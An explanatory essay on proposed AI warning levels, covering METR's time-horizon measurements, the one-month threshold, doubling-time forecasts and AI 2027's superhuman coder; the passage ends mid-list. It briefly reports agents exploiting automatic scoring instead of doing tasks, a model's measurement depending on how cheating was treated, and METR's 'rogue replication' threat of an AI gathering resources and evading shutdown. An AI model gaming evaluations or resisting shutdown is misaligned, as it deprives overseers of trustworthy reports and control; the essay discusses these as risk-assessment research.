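# Task horizons and AI research thresholds proposed as warning levels

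## Three ways to state a warning level

In debates about AI risk, a warning level is a level of capability, set in advance, at which serious concern or stronger precautions should begin. Setting it in advance makes it harder for people to explain away once a system reaches it. Forecasters, independent evaluators and AI companies have all proposed warning levels, many of which concern AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The worry is that an AI doing a large share of this work would speed up the development of its successor, which would do an even larger share. Each round of this feedback loop would leave people less time to check that the new system is safe.

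The proposals take three forms. Some give a length of task. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, chose AI that completes software tasks that would take a person a month. Some name a job that an AI could take over, such as the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from 2025, which would do all the coding in AI research at many times the speed of the best human engineer. Others give a factor by which research speeds up. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has set a threshold at the point where its AI makes two years of progress in one year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop just described).

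The three ways of stating a warning level measure different things, and some are harder to measure than others. An outsider with a set of test tasks can measure the length of task an AI can do. To say that an AI has taken over a job, someone has to judge whether it does all of the job, including the parts nobody wrote down. People still make forecasts in these terms, and thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses the chance that AI able to automate all of AI R&D arrives in 2027. A speed-up factor is harder still to measure, because it compares actual progress with the progress a company would have made without AI, which nobody observes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had 11 weeks of access to the company. They found benchmark scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The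 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Deciding how much of that rise came from AI took judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Measurement is by far the most developed for task length, and forecasters often use it to estimate when the other two warning levels might be reached.

### How METR measures a time horizon

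METR's measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time skilled humans take to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score automatically. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, METR's set of software tasks with measured human completion times, and ranged from one minute to 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, and the other 66 were single steps of up to 30 seconds. In one three-second task, the solver identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a task of just under an hour, the solver writes a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In one eight-hour task, the solver speeds up a tool for testing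 trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. To measure how long tasks take people, METR timed hired professionals, called baseliners, who had about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had no usable human times for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Next, an AI agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps) attempts each task about eight times, though METR's current procedure uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-score them.

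The last step fits a curve to these results, separately for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β come from fitting the curve to the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to calculate with.

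Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and two hours is one fifth of ten, so β × ln 5 = ln 4, which makes β about 0.86. The curve then gives this agent a chance of success of about 88% on a one-hour task, 36% on a twenty-hour task, and 12% on a hundred-hour task.

An 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between about 0.77 and 1, and the success rate on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon between 9% and 14%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of five and a half.

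The gentle slope means that an AI can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on every attempt. The notes to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, report that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore less informative than it seems about one particular dangerous task. The agent may already do that task dependably, even if it is well above the average length the agent can manage.

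People may also want to read figures for very high reliability off the curve. With β at 0.86, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or some three minutes for the agent in the example. METR declines to publish such numbers. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could heavily distort the result.

A more technical doubt is whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs was nearly flat between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the history of the trend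 than for the proposed levels, which lie far above half an hour.

### What the number depends on

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's tracker. The hours also don't measure the volume of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could split the work among a thousand solvers. In late 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, while METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. These figures do not conflict, because Anthropic was describing running time and METR was measuring task difficulty.

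The measured time horizon can change enormously with the choice of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends in these fields, but at different absolute levels. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the differences between fields at orders of magnitude. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear feedback or a changing environment, though performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

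The newest evidence on this comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A horizon that METR computes from tasks with checkable answers provides little evidence about how well models do this sort of work, which includes choosing what to research next.

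A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners are skilled, but they start each task without prior context. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small set of real coding jobs from METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success was in line with the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, which nobody has shown, an insider would need between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours to do 16 hours of contractor work.

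This bears on a dispute about whether the charts mislead. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and on 35% of those estimated at four to eight hours. Applying METR's curve to the midpoint of each range, with β at 0.86, gives a 50% horizon of between two and three hours in both cases, far below what METR measures for the best models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* instead estimates the 80% horizon, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about nine minutes for Google.

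Naam concludes that METR-style charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. This seems right as a warning against reading the hours literally. But part of the gap may depend on whose working speed the hours reflect. If the in-house estimates reflect how fast OpenAI's own staff work, a 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between insiders and contractors could explain much of the gap. Naam himself allows that the difference due to familiarity may be as large as tenfold. The rest would come from the messiness of real work. Separating the two effects would require timing contractors and insiders on the same long research tasks, which nobody has yet done.

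### The horizons METR has measured

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its tracker. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, though Naam gives 4 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

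In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

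The November update gave METR longer tasks to work with. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. The figure is rounded and secondhand, so it is tentative. It also matters whether the figure refers to 50% or 80% success, because the task lengths at those two rates differ by a factor of about five.

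| Model | Month of METR's figure | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | | 25 min | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 3 h 06 min | METR |
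| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week (success rate uncertain) | | | Faisal |

The rows come from more than one version of the test. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated 50% horizons more for the newest models than for older ones. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%, according to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. Neither change is large compared with the intervals.

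Warning levels given in weeks or months must be converted to working hours before they can be compared with these figures. A working day is 8 hours, a working week is 40, and a work-year is about 2,000. A work-month is 167 hours in METR's paper and 160 in *AI 2027*, a difference too small to matter. Reading "a month" as a calendar month, which includes nights and weekends, gives 730 hours and overstates the level more than fourfold. METR's work-month is a little over ten times as long as a 16-hour horizon.

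### How fast the horizon doubles

How soon an AI might cover that distance depends on the doubling time, which is how long the longest measured horizon takes to double. To estimate it, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period, the horizon went from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The doubling time for 80% horizons was 204 days.

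Task horizons have grown faster for recent models. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR's January 2026 estimates gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are about four months. Newsroom America gives that figure for the plot before its November revision, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the revised plot. Even small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in task horizon.

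| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025, original suite | 3.4 times | 23 months |
| 196 days | since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.6 times | 21 months |
| 89 days | since 2024, January 2026 estimates | 17 times | 10 months |
| about 4 months | later readings | 8 times | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update, as reported | 10 times | 12 months |

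The 89-day doubling time deserves the least weight of these estimates, mainly because it covers a short period, so a few strong releases can change the slope of the trend line. It also predates the March correction, but that explains only a little of the gap between 89 days and four months. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, and 20 months at the 89-day pace contain nearly seven doublings.

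Naam objects that real work shows much slower growth, at least for 80% success inside OpenAI between June and October. This objection is more serious than the one about levels, because unfamiliarity with a project would shift every model's horizon by a similar factor without changing the growth rate. But OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks fit the faster pace better. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. By rough arithmetic, on METR's curve, those gains mean the 50% horizon doubled every three to five months. Both growth rates can be right if agents have improved more on hard tasks than in reliability on easy ones, which would make the 80% horizon fall further behind the 50% horizon.

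If a warning level gives a task length but no success rate, the date an AI reaches it depends on whether the rate is assumed to be 50% or 80%. The fivefold difference between the task lengths at those two rates is 2.3 doublings. At one doubling every four months, an AI would reach a given length at 80% success about nine months after reaching it at 50%. At the older pace of one doubling every 207 days, the wait would be about 16 months.

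METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of their length in hours. Kwa and colleagues note that if the suite's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting the humans' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the estimated pace. But a warning level is set in hours, so it depends on the less reliable estimate.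 An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace an AI could pass a stated level about five months earlier or later than METR's chart would show.

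## The one-month level and METR's reasons for it

Kwa and colleagues used their trend line to forecast when an AI would have a 50% horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. When they first published the forecast in March 2025, the longest horizon they had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at about 50 minutes.

METR explains the arithmetic with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A month is 257 times as long, or eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, the figure METR uses in this example, eight doublings take 4.8 years. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the calculation gives a one-month horizon in late 2029. An error in the doubling time would change this date far more than a similar error in o1's measured horizon. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas if each doubling took twice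 as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

To forecast the date, Kwa and colleagues fitted the whole trend and recalculated the date 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise, such as the choice of tasks, chance variation between runs and the spread in human times. The current version of the paper has a central estimate of mid-2029 but gives two different 80% intervals, mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. They probably meant the narrower one, since they describe the interval elsewhere as about two years wide. An earlier version had a central estimate of late 2029 and an interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

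The trend for 2024 and 2025 alone was steeper. METR calculated that if it continued, the median date for reaching the one-month level would be in 2027 or even late 2026. METR had little confidence in this estimate because it used only seven leading models.

Kwa and colleagues considered the largest doubts to be whether the test tasks resemble real work and whether the growth rate will change, and none of these intervals covers either. They thought that training models to act over many steps would probably speed growth up, that limits on computing power might slow it down, and that AI doing AI research would speed it up again. They also pointed out that an AI able to do every task experts can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such an AI, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

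### The argument for choosing a month

Any length of task could serve as the end point of a forecast. Kwa and colleagues chose a month on the strength of three claims:

1. An AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.
2. New employees begin to produce value after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon could therefore learn the background to a job as an employee does, and then do work that depends on it.
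3. METR cannot rule out that an AI able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society, or that it would have the ability to cause catastrophic harm.

The claims about discoveries and onboarding are reasons to think that something important changes at a task horizon of about one month. The claim about harm is the reason to treat that horizon as a warning level, since an AI could reach it and be very useful without being dangerous.

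### Ngo's one-month AGI

The claim about startups and discoveries comes from Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the full range of people's intellectual work. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes a scale of time instead of a single threshold. A t-AGI outperforms most experts on most intellectual tasks when each expert gets time t per task. Ngo confirms in the comments below the post that the AI has no time limit.

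A one-hour AGI would beat experts at exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-day AGI would beat experts at developing a new app or reviewing a scientific paper. For a one-month AGI, Ngo lists carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in new fields, writing software as large as a new operating system, and making novel scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat experts at "basically everything", because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

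Ngo ranks tasks by time because he thinks staying coherent over a long period is very hard, even for people. A long task also takes a language model further from the situations in its training data, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time. He presents these reasons as intuitions and says the value of the framework is an empirical question.

Kwa and colleagues write that a one-month AGI would "necessarily" outperform people at building startups, writing large software and making scientific discoveries. That is too strong, because the definition only requires a system to outperform people on most tasks, and it could do so while failing at scientific discovery. Ngo's list gives examples of what he thinks a month-long task involves, but the definition doesn't guarantee any particular one.

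A more serious difficulty is that METR forecasts AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but add that such an AI may be quite generally capable, because progress in different areas has gone together in the past. The difference is still large, because none of their tasks requires using a mouse or working with or against other people or agents. Founding a startup and supervising a large project consist largely of working with other people.

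The 50% success rate is less of a problem than it first appears. A task's length is an average of the times of the people who succeeded, so roughly half of them took longer, and others failed altogether. A person given exactly a month for a "one-month" task would therefore finish it about half the time at best. An AI with a one-month 50% horizon would be about level with that person. Ngo's standard is higher, since his AI must beat most experts, but the difference in reliability is small compared with the difference in breadth.

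The range of tasks an AI can do can matter more than their length. One commenter on Ngo's post argued that an AI able to do nearly all intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes, would already be automating large parts of AI research. Recent models have software horizons dozens of times as long, and AI research still depends on people. The commenter may have been wrong, but these horizons are not a fair test of the claim, because a model that fails half of its hour-long software tasks is very different from one that can do nearly everything a person can do in half an hour. A warning level in hours means little without a stated range of tasks and success rate.

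### Two kinds of month

Another commenter objected that month-long tasks differ too much to be a single level of difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and the commenter thought AI would soon be able to do it, if it couldn't already. Designing a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had taken the commenter a month or two, but most of that time was spent inventing concepts for a device unlike anything described on the internet. By the end, they could immediately say how a change to the laser would affect everything else. They expected that language models would never do this kind of work without algorithmic breakthroughs.

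Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but he predicted that it would master them closer together in time than people would expect without his framework. He also disputed the example of summarizing a book as an easy month-long task. He argued that a good expert who spent a whole month on a summary would explore the book's ideas in depth, and that AI would take much longer to match that than to produce a passable summary.

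METR's observations give the objection some support. Kwa and colleagues found that models struggled when they could not easily check an answer, and that they often guessed at how a piece of software worked before looking for its instructions. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the solver to work out a hidden function that they could not test freely. The lidar designer was doing the same thing on a larger scale. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so these weaknesses may be gone. But in METR's tasks from November 2026, models still could not design an AI evaluation that METR's staff judged useful, which also requires deciding what is worth finding out.

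This weakens the inference from a time horizon on software tasks to the abilities on Ngo's list, because the items that worry people most, above all scientific discovery, involve months of exploratory work. It doesn't prove that AI systems can't do such work.

### Onboarding

The onboarding claim addresses a weakness of the time horizon. METR times people who start without background, but much valuable work depends on background. If an AI could acquire it, the ability to work usefully for a month would let it do both work that requires background and work that doesn't. The month describes how hard the learning is for a person, though an AI might read a company's files in an afternoon.

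Kwa and colleagues qualify the number, noting that onboarding "can last from a few weeks to more than a year" and that employees often start to produce value midway through. Half of three weeks is 60 working hours, and half of a year is about 1,000. These are four doublings apart, or 16 months at a doubling time of four months. The onboarding argument therefore supports a level between one and a half weeks and six months, and a month is a reasonable round number in that range.

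The argument also assumes that an AI with a one-month horizon can do the month-long task of learning a job. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background, so good results on them are only indirect evidence of this ability. A month-long project builds up its own background, and an AI will fail if it forgets its earlier decisions, but it can remember those and still be bad at absorbing decisions made by other people.

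METR has some direct evidence on this point, though it is old and limited. Kwa and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five jobs from METR's own software, the same jobs they used to compare contractors with maintainers. One job took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, a ratio of 16. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work earned only a quarter of the marks. The easiest job for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The models failed at it in about 30 attempts.

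The models and the contractors failed for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out what they were, while the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger body of code. This counts against the onboarding claim, because onboarding is mostly for learning to navigate a large project, whereas a contractor can look up a tool in minutes.

It is also unclear how much work the one-month level represents, because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio held for long tasks, a month of contractor work would take an experienced employee only 9 to 33 hours. An AI would need a horizon of 5 to 18 contractor-months to do what such an employee does in a month. If its horizon doubled every four months, it would get there 9 to 17 months after reaching the one-month level.

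But the ratio may well shrink as tasks get longer. In the two jobs above, the contractors took 76 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed startup time than a constant multiple. An extra hour and a half is negligible in a month of work. Two jobs are far too few to settle this, and a month-long project surely takes more getting used to than a five-minute fix. Still, the onboarding claim is more plausible if the startup time is mostly fixed, since a contractor who has been on a project for a month is no longer an outsider.

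### Evidence from messier work

Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure how much the tidiness of their tasks raises AI performance. They rated the tasks in HCAST and the machine-learning set on 16 properties that make work messy, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes or real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these properties, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper has between 9 and 15.

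Each additional messiness point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. If an AI succeeds half the time on tasks of average messiness, its success rate would fall to about 3% on a task with 9 points, which is 5.8 points above average. That extrapolation is unreliable because it goes far outside the data. The estimate is also biased against AI, because the researchers chose properties they expected to cause models trouble. But they found that longer tasks tend to be messier, so typical month-long projects are probably near or above the top of the messiness range METR tested.

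The trend in success rates supported METR's forecast more than their level did. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks. If that continued, messiness would delay an AI that can do a month of real work, but would not prevent it. Results on such short tasks are weak evidence about month-long ones, but there is no better evidence so far.

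Automatic scoring also makes AI look more capable than it is. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Tests show only that code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to check. A reviewer also considers whether other people can read and maintain it. Readability and maintainability should matter more in a month-long task than in an hour-long one, because the fourth week's work has to build on the first week's.

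The length of month-long tasks is also hard to estimate, since few evaluators will pay enough people to work for a month on the same problem. Kwa and colleagues checked some estimates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software that other people had sorted by expected length. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. The estimates may therefore be better for longer tasks, though two tasks of a few hours are weak evidence about tasks of 167 hours.

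### What "cannot rule out" supports

Kwa and colleagues weakened their claim about danger when they revised their paper. In the earlier version, they wrote that it "intuitively seems" that a system with a one-month horizon would be transformative, even at 50% reliability, and might have abilities that could threaten society with catastrophe. In the current version, they write only that they cannot rule this out. The revision also moved the forecast dates somewhat earlier.

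The weaker claim may be the better basis for a warning level. If evaluators could rule out catastrophe below some level but not above it, it would be sensible to begin precautions there even if catastrophe remained unlikely, just as people install smoke alarms without expecting a fire.

But "cannot rule out" doesn't justify choosing one month in particular. Someone who cannot rule out catastrophe at 167 hours may be equally unable to rule it out at 100 or 50. To justify one month as the level where concern should start, METR would need to argue that shorter horizons are safe, and the paper contains no such argument. Kwa and colleagues think AI research will likely be substantially automated once the best horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring the one-month level sooner. If the concern is a feedback loop in AI research, their reasoning implies that the loop would start before horizons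 reach one month.

Whether 50% reliability is enough to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. An attacker who can try again and check the results doesn't need a reliable system. If attempts were independent, five with a 50% chance of success would succeed at least once 97% of the time. An AI's attempts are not independent, though. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and no number of attempts would help with those. METR's tasks also rarely penalize a single mistake, whereas an AI hiding from the police or a fraud department may get only one chance and would need a success rate well above 50%.

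### How far away a month is now

Kwa and colleagues' main forecast has fitted later models less well than the steeper trend they treated as a doubtful alternative. On the forecast's 207-day trend, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to between five and six hours by March 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite in between.

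A one-month horizon (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, a factor of 10.4. It is 2.1 doublings from the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, if that figure is for 50% success.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 700 days | early 2028 | 14 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | spring 2027 | 8 months |
| 89 days | 300 days | January 2027 | 6 months |

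The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so the one-month level may be closer than it implies. METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which puts one month between 1.6 and 4.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the date could be anywhere from October 2026 to August 2027. The choice of growth rate makes a similar difference. Even the slowest rate in the table gives a date more than a year before the central estimate of mid-2029.

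The reported work week is probably a figure for 50% success, because METR's headline figures are for 50%. If it were for 80%, the 50% horizon would be about five times as long, or 200 hours, and the model would already have passed METR's one-month level.

A one-month horizon at 80% success is much further off. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of one month (167 hours). An AI would reach one month in early 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in mid-2029 if it doubled every 207 days.

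All of these dates are for software tasks with checkable answers, with length measured by how long contractors take to do them. They don't apply to Ngo's one-month AGI, or to an AI that can do everything an employee does in a month.

### The shorter horizons in METR's evaluation reports

METR has also tested individual models for danger before or soon after release, which has required it to say what horizon would be too low to worry about. In November 2025 it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR asked whether that model, or anything OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months, could enable either of two dangers. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off a rapid acceleration. The other is what METR calls rogue replication, in which an AI acquires the money and computers it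 needs to run on its own and evades attempts to shut it down.

To project six months ahead, METR resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days before releasing them, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and it concluded that even 20 hours was below what a model would need to pose catastrophic risk through either danger.

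METR gives several reasons. An AI with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding an old video game by playing it or writing a text adventure to a specification. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed all five attempts at the text adventure and all five at another task of similar length. The 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so the AI would also fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take a day. Agents also did worse in practice than on tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a study of early-2025 tools, METR had found little or no benefit to experienced open-source developers, even on short tasks.

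METR's most useful reason is that checking the AI's work limits how much faster people can go. If people must still spend a tenth of the original time reviewing and correcting the AI's code, they can't work more than ten times as fast, even if the AI does everything else instantly. METR thinks careful review takes more than a tenth of the time, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need an AI that people can leave almost unsupervised.

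Failures limit the speedup in the same way. Suppose that reviewing takes no time but people have to redo whatever the AI gets wrong. An AI that succeeds half the time then makes them at most twice as fast, and one that succeeds 80% of the time makes them at most five times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires a success rate of at least 90%. On METR's curve, with β at 0.86 as in the earlier examples, the 90% horizon is about one thirteenth of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 20 hours therefore corresponds to a 90% horizon of about an hour and a half, and one of 167 hours to about 13 hours.

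This rough calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI repairs its own failures, but it provides a better reason for a level near a month than any in the paper. Researchers can divide much of their work into pieces of a day or two and hand them to the AI. They would gain much less from handing over pieces of an hour and a half, because someone would have to keep planning the pieces and joining them.

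METR's 20 hours differs from the month in that it marks a horizon at which METR still considered the danger low, not the point at which danger begins. Models have since passed it, and the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is twice as long. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above the 13 hours 25 minutes that it had treated as a worst case for April 2026. That projection was for OpenAI's models and Claude Mythos Preview is Anthropic's, so the forecast did not strictly fail, but an upper bound meant to hold for six months had not held across the industry. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating.

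So the best models now appear to have horizons between one that METR considered too short for catastrophe and one at which it cannot rule catastrophe out. That gap is about three doublings, or a year at the recent pace. METR's argument of November 2025 doesn't cover this range, so showing that a model in it is safe requires other evidence, such as how well the company controls its AI agents or how much they are actually speeding up its research. METR now asks for both kinds of evidence. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its proposal to developers, METR's question about AI research is how much automation is accelerating the growth of capabilities inside the company.

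## The horizon a superhuman coder would need in AI 2027

METR picked a task length and asked what an AI with that horizon might be able to do. *AI 2027* instead starts with a job, all the coding in AI research, and estimates the horizon an AI would need to take it over.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could use, with 5% of its computing budget, to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would, on average, complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that types quickly but makes many false starts doesn't qualify. The tasks are the coding tasks of AI research, such as writing and running the code for an experiment, in any field that a researcher at the company knows.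 The definition excludes thinking up experiments and deciding which to run first. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Lifland and Jurkovic expected companies to spend on automating research by the time a superhuman coder arrived.

A company with 200 research engineers could run 6,000 such agents. In an eight-hour day, each would finish what takes the best engineer 240 hours, or six weeks, and together they would do about 720 years of that engineer's work. Lifland gives another version in Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. In this version, an AI is a superhuman coder if a company would be just as happy with it as with 30 copies of each of its engineers, all working 30 times as fast but without AI. This is slightly easier to meet because it copies the average engineers along with the best one.

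The definition requires low cost and speed as well as skill. An AI that coded as well as the best engineer would still not qualify if it cost too much to run in such numbers. A time horizon measures only skill, so Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimate how long it would take to make the AI cheap and fast enough.

### Why coding would be the turning point

A superhuman coder matters in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) because of how much it would speed up the research that produces its successors. The paper measures this speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks it would take without AI to make the algorithmic progress made in one week with AI. Algorithmic progress means getting more capable AI out of the same computing power.

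They estimate that coding itself would go about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and choose what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the overall gain by multiplying five factors:

- The company can concentrate its chips on its most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times). Normally it divides them among teams, because one team's chips would sit idle while the team wrote code.
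- Researchers find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- Agents catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
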